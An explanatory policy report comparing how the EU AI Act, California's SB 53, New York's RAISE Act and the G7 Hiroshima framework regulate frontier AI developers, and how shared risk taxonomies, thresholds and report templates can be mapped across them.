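# Designing AI safety research for use under several regulatory regimes

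## Which four regimes are at issue, and what does each ask for?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of these rules have come into force since August 2025. Before then, the larger developers wrote safety documents voluntarily, and each decided which dangers to cover and how much to publish. The three laws that now matter most to these developers are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can also report voluntarily under the Hiroshima framework of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Each of these four regimes, whether a law or a voluntary scheme, has its own authority, scope and required documents.

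Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. It then has to write up that one test several times. In Europe, it reports the results to the regulator before the model goes on the market and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. In California, it publishes a summary on its website at release. New York will require much the same summary, under a different law administered by a different office. The Hiroshima questions are about how the organisation tests its models in general, so this result may barely appear in the answers. Researchers have begun to write risk lists, danger thresholds and report templates meant to serve all of these purposes, and whether they can depends first on what each regime requires.

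### The European Union

The AI Act's safety duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable of these models. The main test is how much computing was used to train the model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally falls under the duties if it is or will be available in the EU. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it, according to a comparison of the laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models (last updated July 2026).

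The Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and track and report serious incidents. The detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 whose Safety and Security chapter sets out steps a developer can follow to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign still has the same duties under the Act, and must satisfy the regulator by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means".

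Signatories write two main documents and send both to the AI Office. The safety framework covers the whole company and explains how the developer assesses severe risks, decides whether they are acceptable and divides responsibility for them internally. The model report, due before a model goes on the EU market, describes the model, its capabilities, its safeguards and any role outside evaluators played, and gives the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. Signatories publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They must also report serious incidents, on deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

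Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so there is still very little experience of how it will judge a document shaped by someone else's method.

### California

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times Europe's threshold, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

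The law addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The European list is somewhat different.

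A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. Breaking it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report*, California's version of the model report, for each new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. Developers send two other kinds of document to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them. Large developers send a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

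Neither SB 53 nor its New York counterpart explicitly requires any specific test, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The developer has to describe its thresholds and report its assessments, but it largely chooses both, which leaves a good deal of room for outside research.

### New York

Many web pages still describe a version of the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) that New York has since replaced. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December that year, having already agreed on changes with lawmakers. In a memorandum issued with her signature, she objected that the bill as drafted "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency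 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill followed in January 2026. It passed the second chamber on 11 March and she signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's summary on Mondaq.

The amendment to New York's RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S. 8828, repeals the whole article and replaces it with one that uses California's thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, and California's definition of catastrophic risk. Under the December text, as summarised in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing. The text also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one or its output) at a computing cost above $5 million. Developers had to test before deployment whether a model posed an "unreasonable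 risk" of harm, defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Only the 10^26 line and the $1 billion figure carry over from that text, so a compliance template that still contains a 100-person test or a compute-cost line is out of date.

What remains of New York's law is close to California's SB 53. Large developers publish a framework, add risk summaries to their transparency reports and file quarterly summaries on internal use. The differences are mostly administrative, though some would matter a great deal in a crisis. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. The law covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited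 universities. It has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

METR and Gluck also read the framework requirement somewhat differently. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" ten subjects, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training). California's law uses "approaches" instead of "handles". METR considers New York's requirement more detailed. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no substantive difference, or at most may hint that New York is more interested in what the company actually does. Until New York issues rules or brings a case, a cautious developer would presumably write its framework to meet the more demanding reading and use the same text in both states.

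The law is overseen by a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported. Its registration portal opened on 10 November, and large developers must sign up by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Registration means filing a disclosure statement, which has no equivalent in SB 53. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The company must renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Operating without a statement can bring a penalty of $1,000 a day. Under the department's current guidance, the quarterly summaries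 are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new centre at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced systems independently and review the companies' frameworks with DIGIT.

The New York law's duties add to those under other laws, so a California filing does not by itself satisfy New York's requirements. DIGIT can also make rules, including rules that add reporting requirements or oblige companies to send it their frameworks, so New York's list of required documents could grow without another vote in the legislature. In California, by contrast, a state department can only recommend changes to the law's key definitions.

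Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

### The Hiroshima framework

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Some actions overlap with the three laws, such as identifying and reducing risks before and after release, reporting incidents and securing models. Others are less closely related to those laws, such as marking AI-generated content, supporting technical standards, protecting personal data and directing AI towards global problems like climate and health.

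The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the reporting framework. Organisations complete a questionnaire about their practices under the 11 actions, and the OECD publishes their answers. The current version, 2.0, dates from May 2026. Participation is voluntary, and there is no compute threshold, revenue test or penalty.

A European or Californian model report also covers a single model, while a Hiroshima submission covers the whole organisation. Somebody can check a model report against that model's test results. A Hiroshima submission could truthfully describe a careful testing programme without showing whether a recent model passed.

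| Regime | Who is covered | Main documents | Who receives them | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions in both directions | Incident reports under the Act; safety framework and model report under the Code | AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Act binding since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026; Code voluntary |
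| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency report, quarterly internal-use summary, incident report (15 days) | The public for the first two; Office of Emergency Services for the others | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2026 text | California's thresholds, plus a link to New York | California's four, with incident reports in 72 hours, plus a disclosure statement | The public for the first two; DIGIT for the others | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
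| G7 Hiroshima framework | Any organisation that chooses to report | Answers about practices under 11 actions | OECD, which publishes them | Voluntary; version 2.0 dates from May 2026 |

### Shared outputs and crosswalks

A *shared output* is a piece of safety research that its writers intend for use under more than one regime. Most shared outputs are one of three kinds. The first, a *risk taxonomy*, is an ordered list of risk categories with rules for deciding what falls under each. The rules matter more than the category names because two companies can both have a "cyber" category and still disagree about whether it covers a model that writes malicious code on a user's instructions, or only one that attacks a network unsupervised.

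A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability, such as meaningful help with a biological weapon, at which a developer must assess or reduce risk further. A *coverage threshold*, such as 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue, determines whether a law applies. Legislators have fixed the coverage thresholds of the two state laws in statute, so research won't change them. Capability thresholds are more open because both states leave large developers to define their own.

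The remaining kind, a *report format*, is a template for a framework or a model report that sets out the headings, the evidence that goes under each, and how detailed that evidence should be.

Anyone who wants to use any of these under several regimes has to work out which item in one corresponds to which item in another. A *crosswalk* is a table that records these matches. For example, in the row for "document due at a model's release", the European entry is the safety and security model report, California and New York both have the transparency report, and Hiroshima has no direct match. But the European report has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas the state reports need only summarise the assessments and their results. If the crosswalk only listed the documents side by side, a company might submit its Californian summary to the EU, which would not be enough. A useful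 crosswalk therefore also records the kind of match: the same, broader, narrower, partial or none.

The number of crosswalks needed depends on how they are arranged. If each pair of regimes has its own crosswalk, *n* regimes need *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the four here (the EU, California, New York and Hiroshima) need six. The alternative is a hub, a common list of risks or report items to which each regime has a single crosswalk, so *n* regimes need *n* crosswalks and these four need four. The two arrangements need the same number for three regimes, but the gap grows quickly after that. Ten regimes need 45 crosswalks in pairs and 10 through a hub.

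Maintenance probably matters more than the number of crosswalks needed at the start. Adding Illinois as a fifth regime would require four new pairwise crosswalks, or one new link to the hub. New York's rewrite of its law in March 2026 and the new version of the Hiroshima framework two months later each affected three crosswalks in a full pairwise set, but would affect only one link in a hub.

Counting crosswalks slightly overstates the hub's advantage. The count treats all crosswalks as equal work, although the one between California and New York is short because the two texts are so alike, and it leaves out the work of building the hub and keeping it current. A hub also requires two translations between any pair of regimes, where a direct crosswalk requires one. If the common list lacks a distinction that the European and New York rules both draw, that distinction is lost, even though a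 direct comparison of the two texts would have kept it.

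## How can outside research come to count under each regime?

A risk taxonomy can match all four regimes and still have no legal effect, because researchers can't make a developer use it or a regulator read it. It has legal effect only if someone with a duty or power under the law uses it, and how much depends on who uses it and how.

The weakest degree of force is *citation*, where a developer or an authority mentions the research in a document without creating any duty. In *adoption*, a developer writes the research into its own safety framework, for instance by using a published capability threshold. In *endorsement*, a regulator recommends or requires the method, in guidance or in a rule. The strongest degree is *substitution*, where a regulator accepts the output in place of something it would otherwise require, so a developer who has written one report doesn't have to write another.

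No authority in the four regimes appears to have endorsed a shared output or accepted one as a substitute, so a shared output can at most be described as adopted. Outsiders may find even that hard to confirm, because a developer can use a method without naming its source. The regimes are very new, which partly explains the lack of official recognition, but the legal texts also limit how far each authority could go.

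### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* gives outside research the most direct way to count. Its digest says a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". National and international standards come from recognised standards bodies, so a taxonomy from a university group or a nonprofit would have to count as an industry-consensus best practice. For that, other developers presumably need to be using it already. As more companies adopt a method, its claim to be consensus practice gets stronger, and it becomes harder for the next company to explain why it does something else.

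This duty only requires a developer to explain how it deals with outside standards, not to meet any particular one. But as METR notes, the commitments in a published framework bind the developer. Suppose a company promises in its framework that before every release it will run a published test of whether the model can help with biological weapons. If it then releases a model without running the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty, even though the statute doesn't mention the test. Illinois's annual audits will also check whether a developer followed its framework, including any outside methods in it, but not whether the model is safe.

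This is easier for researchers because they have to persuade one company instead of a legislature. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to weaken the method, since a precise threshold is easier to breach than a vague one. A developer might adopt the general idea of a published threshold and leave out the number that made it useful. It can also revise the framework later.

Research has a much longer route to changing who the law covers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the California Department of Technology can recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model", but the legislature has to adopt them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change these definitions by rule, but the final version dropped that power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law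 partly because it "lacks updateability". The group wants any federal law to let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, which could include minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's own commitments. A good method could then become binding on every developer, including those that had not chosen to use it.

SB 53 allows substitution in one narrow case. If the Office of Emergency Services designates a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, a developer can follow the federal rule instead. This helps researchers only if a federal agency first puts their work into its own rule or guidance.

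### New York

Adoption works much the same way in New York, where large developers must also follow their own frameworks. If a company drops a shared method and the change is material, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, according to National Law Review, so outsiders would at least find out.

New York differs from California mainly in that its Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the law "as needed", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The department could, for example, specify what a quarterly risk summary must contain and take the headings from a shared report format. That would be endorsement, and large developers would have little choice about using the format, but so far this is only a possibility.

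Outside research can also come to count through the legislature, though more slowly. From 1 January 2028, the department will report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it can recommend updates to the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The report will also include anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, which researchers could use to check whether the categories in their taxonomies match what goes wrong in practice.

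The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, the Binghamton University centre that will help DIGIT review frameworks, may be a more practical route than either of these. Its reviewers will need a common way to compare every large developer's framework, and a published taxonomy or checklist is an obvious candidate. If the centre adopted one, developers would probably hear about it and start writing their frameworks to match well before any rule required it. This influence would be informal, because the department keeps the power to make rules and a developer would not break the law merely by ignoring the centre's preferred checklist.

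Under New York's law, a developer can put its transparency report inside a larger document, such as a system card or model card, and "shall be deemed in compliance", as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the statute. Developers commonly publish these cards alongside new models, and the model card began as a proposal by machine-learning researchers. The card must still contain the required information, so a developer whose card left out the risk summaries would not comply.

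### The European Union

The AI Act gives providers of models with systemic risk three ways to show compliance. They can follow an approved code of practice or a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Providers that do neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", according to the provision METR quotes.

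Outside research can count under the Code of Practice because signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to model evaluations of at least that standard. New research can therefore raise the requirement without an amendment to the Code. For example, a test that was good enough in 2025 may no longer be by 2027. But the phrase doesn't specify whose research counts. A developer will cite the papers that support the methods it already uses, and the AI Office may have read different ones.

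The Code normally calls for independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, but a signatory can do without them if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Comparable results from a shared test run on both models would make that easier to argue, but the argument would then depend heavily on that one test.

Harmonised standards have more force. A developer that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator assumes it has met the duties the standard covers unless shown otherwise. If a standards body wrote a shared evaluation method into such a standard, the method would come close to substitution within the EU. The researchers would first have to persuade the standards body to adopt the method, which might change a lot in the process.

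A company that has not signed the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, could base its case for "alternative adequate means" on a shared taxonomy and report format. If the Commission accepted the case, the next company to use the same format would have a helpful precedent but no guarantee, because its evidence would be different.

Outside experts drafted one document that now has official backing, the Code. The AI Office invited them to write it for Europe alone, so it is not strictly a shared output, although researchers elsewhere can borrow from it.

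### The Hiroshima framework

Under the Hiroshima framework, outside research can at most be cited. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire connects to the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, where organisations can reference tools they already use or contribute new ones (OECD, 2026). A research group's risk test could therefore appear in the catalogue and then in a developer's published answers. The developer would be reporting that it uses the test, without promising to keep using it, and the OECD would not be certifying that the test works.

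The audience is broad but incomplete. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under the new version when the OECD announced it. They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The OECD encouraged organisations to submit reports by 1 September 2026 for its next analytical review. That review might show whether developers of frontier models use any of the same tools. If they do, that would be useful evidence for a claim of industry consensus in California.

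### Why a format can fit two laws without either authority accepting it

A template fits a law if it has a place for everything the law requires, but acceptance is a decision by an authority. In the two states, no authority has to make that decision when a model comes out. Developers publish their transparency reports on their own websites without asking for approval. If California's attorney general does nothing about a report, it may be adequate, or nobody may have looked at it closely. The attorney general could still bring a case later over a false statement in the report, even if it has every required heading.

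In Europe, the AI Office receives the model report directly. The template can help the office find the developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk, but the office can still disagree with them.

Each authority also decides only for its own regime. If DIGIT told developers that it preferred a particular format, California's Office of Emergency Services would be free to ignore that preference. Both states allow a developer to agree on a different reasonable schedule for its summaries of internal-use risks, as METR notes for California and National Law Review for New York, so a company that wanted one filing calendar for both would have to ask each office. A regulator would be obliged to accept work done for another only if governments had an agreement like the one they have for chemical test data, and the four AI regimes have none.

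### How a change in the law can undo the fit

Legislators can remove or change these routes for outside research. The largest change under discussion is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. It would create a federal regime for developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, run by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the state laws, but a template written for California would need changes in several places.

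| Subject | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a "large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Weapons in the definition of catastrophic risk | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Help that is not publicly available with any of these or with a cyber weapon |
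| Outside practice in frameworks | Standards and industry-consensus best practices | "Widely-accepted" approaches, best practices, frameworks and methods |
| Report formats | Largely up to the developer, though New York can make rules | The Under Secretary may prescribe them |

The wording on outside practice is slightly more favorable to researchers, because a taxonomy is more clearly a "framework" or a "method" than a "standard". The power over formats could help researchers if a federal official copies a shared template, or hurt them if the official issues a different one that makes the shared template useless.

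The bill would also create a new route to endorsement. Developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses whether their safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, the organisation would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. A shared test included in a successful plan would have official approval for that use. The test would lose that approval if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete, because the Under Secretary would then have to revoke the licence.

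Much depends on whether federal law preempts, or displaces, state law. Section 9(b) of the bill's July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that changes this to "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the bill. She had not released the full revised text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

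These versions differ greatly in how many crosswalks someone would have to maintain. If the July text displaced the California and New York duties, three regimes would remain (federal, European and Hiroshima), requiring three pairwise crosswalks. If a federal floor left both state laws in force, there would be five regimes and ten crosswalks.

A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. The answer may differ by clause. The July bill would require annual independent audits, which California does not, but a state might set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, developers would have to follow a mix of federal and state duties, and a template built around either law alone would miss some of them.

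Critics of the July text also worried about a gap between the old duties and the new ones. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill overall, said it wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks, and developers at least a year to publish one. A commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, warns that the ban on state rules could remain even if a court struck down the transparency sections, because nothing in the bill ties preemption to the federal duties. A developer that had adopted a shared threshold might then be free to abandon it, because neither state nor federal law would make its framework binding.

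The bill's prospects have changed since the summer. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers let AI do much of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement). Most crosswalks would presumably need a new row for this requirement.

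If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it lapses and someone has to introduce it again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a 1 December panel where a Utah state legislator and the head of a privacy group both doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. The head of a technology trade association expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. The Justice Department also has a task force, under a December 2025 executive order, for challenging state AI laws in court. The state laws will probably still apply for most of 2027, but anyone who builds a crosswalk on them would be wise to record which version of each text it uses.

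## Can one list of risks serve all four regimes?

Even if none of these laws changed again, a single risk taxonomy would be hard to apply to all four regimes because they cover different dangers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks up to June 2026, finds broad agreement on how developers should manage risk: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. The frameworks agree much less on what to govern, including which models, which risks and how much harm. The comparison covers six US state bills, the EU's Code of Practice, a proposal by Anthropic and the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, but not Hiroshima.

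### The lists side by side

The Code requires signatories always to identify and analyse four "specified" systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The definitions describe what could go wrong and set no minimum for deaths or dollar losses (*Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code's text).

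California's list is part of its definition of catastrophic risk, so an item on it counts only if a single incident could also cause more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording, so a taxonomy can treat the two states' lists as one.

| Danger | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | State entry compared with the EU's |
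|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier for malicious actors | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Narrower |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | A cyberattack by the model with no meaningful human oversight | Partial match |
| Serious crime | Not specified | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by the model with no meaningful human oversight | No direct match |
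| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | The model evading the control of its developer or user | Narrower |
| Manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not listed | No match |
| Other risks | The developer must search for them | Outside the definition | No match |

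The row for cyberattacks is probably the easiest to get wrong, because a crosswalk that matches entries by the word "cyber" would hide a difference in what the regimes cover. Suppose a criminal uses a model to find flaws in a hospital network and write the code to exploit them. The Code's definition covers this if the attack is large and sophisticated enough, since it includes making such attacks easier for people. In California and New York, the cyberattack provision doesn't apply while the criminal is supervising the model, however much damage the attack does.

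The state laws also have exclusions that the Code's four definitions lack. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

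The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct gives examples of risks that deserve attention, such as weapons, cyberattacks and threats to democratic values, but none of them triggers a test or a filing. An organisation describes how it identifies risks and can use whatever categories it likes.

### Europe's search for other risks

A developer that assessed only the four specified risks would not meet the Code's requirements. Measure 2.1 also requires signatories to look for others, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives about a dozen examples, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as four risks that providers must always assess plus others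 they are expected to find.

The search has three steps. The developer first compiles a list of candidate risks, using general research, information about its own and similar models, and records of serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of each candidate. Finally, it decides which are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Many of the examples would presumably fail this test for a given model. Biased answers, for instance, can do real harm, but weaker models give them too, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models' capabilities.

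Outside researchers can contribute to this process. When signatories compile candidate risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and other initiatives that the office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. If the office endorsed a group that maintained a shared taxonomy, signatories would have to consider the risks in it, though they could still conclude that a particular risk was not systemic.

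California and New York do not require such a search. A developer can assess extra risks, but it is unclear whether a promise to do so would bind it. SB 53 defines the frameworks that bind large developers as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If a company put a section on voter manipulation in the same document and then ignored it, its lawyers could argue that the section was never legally part of the framework.

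### How researchers build a taxonomy

Researchers who build a taxonomy from documents begin by choosing the texts. They then code them, which means marking each passage that describes a risk and giving it a label, and group similar labels into broader categories. To find out whether the labels are clear, they can have two people code the same passages separately and compare the results. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would happen by luck:

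κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which the two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 passages into "cyber" and "not cyber". Each puts half of them under "cyber", and they agree on 80. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A low kappa would be a problem for a legal crosswalk, because two companies could follow the same rules and still file the same danger under different headings.

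*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is an early example of a taxonomy that spans several jurisdictions. It draws on eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line themselves rather than use language models, which might have made things up. They identified 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 categories, then 16, and then four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

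How much two policies agree depends on which of these levels one compares. OpenAI's usage policy and Google's policy for its Gemma models both restrict certain kinds of legal, medical and financial advice, which fall under the category "advice in heavily regulated industries". At the most detailed level, Google's policy also covers accounting and government services, which none of the other developers' policies mention. A chart of the 45 categories would hide this difference, but a chart of all 314 detailed ones would show it. The EU and California rules likewise match on the category "cyber" but differ in the details.

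*AIR 2024* is a useful model for this work, but nobody could use it unchanged under the four regimes. It predates the Code and both state laws. It excludes developers' safety frameworks by design, because it compares what companies forbid their users to do with what governments forbid. Its methods description gives no figure for agreement between coders, so it is hard to tell how many of the 314 distinctions another team would have drawn.

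Taxonomies built this way also reflect their sources' priorities. Only six of the 13 sets of company policies in *AIR 2024* explicitly discussed systems operating autonomously in unsafe ways, whereas more than ten covered each kind of attack on computer security. Just over a year later, California enacted a definition of catastrophic risk in which two of the three routes involve a model acting without human oversight or escaping human control. Ranking risks in 2024 by how often companies mentioned them would have put unsafe autonomy too low.

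### Later taxonomies

Newer lists are shorter or organised differently, and some use the laws' terms with different meanings. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers eight kinds of risk under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its "systemic risks" are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, while the EU's four specified systemic risks appear under the other two headings. A crosswalk that matched the phrase "systemic risk" would therefore pair the wrong risks.

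The word "catastrophic" causes a similar problem. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report whose contributors come mainly from Chinese companies and research institutes, sorts risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. The last area covers only widespread consequences that are hard to reverse and might threaten humanity's long-term survival. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's test for a catastrophe but would probably fall under misuse and crime in this report's scheme.

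The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from existing taxonomies and sorts them both by subject and by cause, such as whether a person or an AI system was responsible and whether the harm was intended. Classifying by cause could help with the state laws, which depend heavily on whether a human was supervising. A template framework from METR (2025) follows the Code more closely. It uses the four specified risks as its main categories and includes a process for finding more.

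Analysts disagree about whether all these lists are converging. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that China, the EU and the US states are independently reaching similar conclusions about catastrophic risks. It points out that the dangers in SB 53 closely parallel those in China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which include weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. CSIS puts more weight on the differences. Both are right about the texts they compare, because Zhang and colleagues mostly compare headings, while CSIS also looks at the kinds and amounts of harm. The differences matter more for a shared taxonomy, since a developer has to decide whether a particular test result belongs in a particular filing.

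The word "independently" is harder to defend. CSIS attributes the similarities to the same companies, academics and civil society groups taking part in several processes at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's Code. The overlap between the lists is therefore weaker evidence that they are complete than it would be if unconnected groups had written them.

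### Union and intersection

A merged list can be the *union*, which contains everything that any regime lists, or the *intersection*, which contains only what all of them list. If California's serious crimes count as one item, its list has four entries (weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime and loss of control). The Code's list also has four. Three headings appear on both lists, so the intersection has three entries and the union has 4 + 4 − 3 = 5.

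Hiroshima has no list of risks, so the intersection of all four regimes is strictly empty, and in practice an intersection can cover only the three laws. Adding another law to the comparison may shrink the intersection or enlarge the union, but never the reverse. CSIS finds a slightly different common core of weapons, serious crime and cyberattacks in the US bills. Loss of control is missing because California's vetoed 2024 bill did not include it.

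A list of only the risks that all four regimes share is short, and nearly every regulator has a reason to care about what's on it. But a developer that relied on it would fail to comply with the EU's Code, because it would never assess manipulation. It would also miss risks under the three shared headings if the list included only what the regimes' definitions have in common. "Cyberattacks" would then cover only large, sophisticated attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that could cause mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage. That would exclude a criminal's attack on a hospital, which is a more familiar kind of danger.

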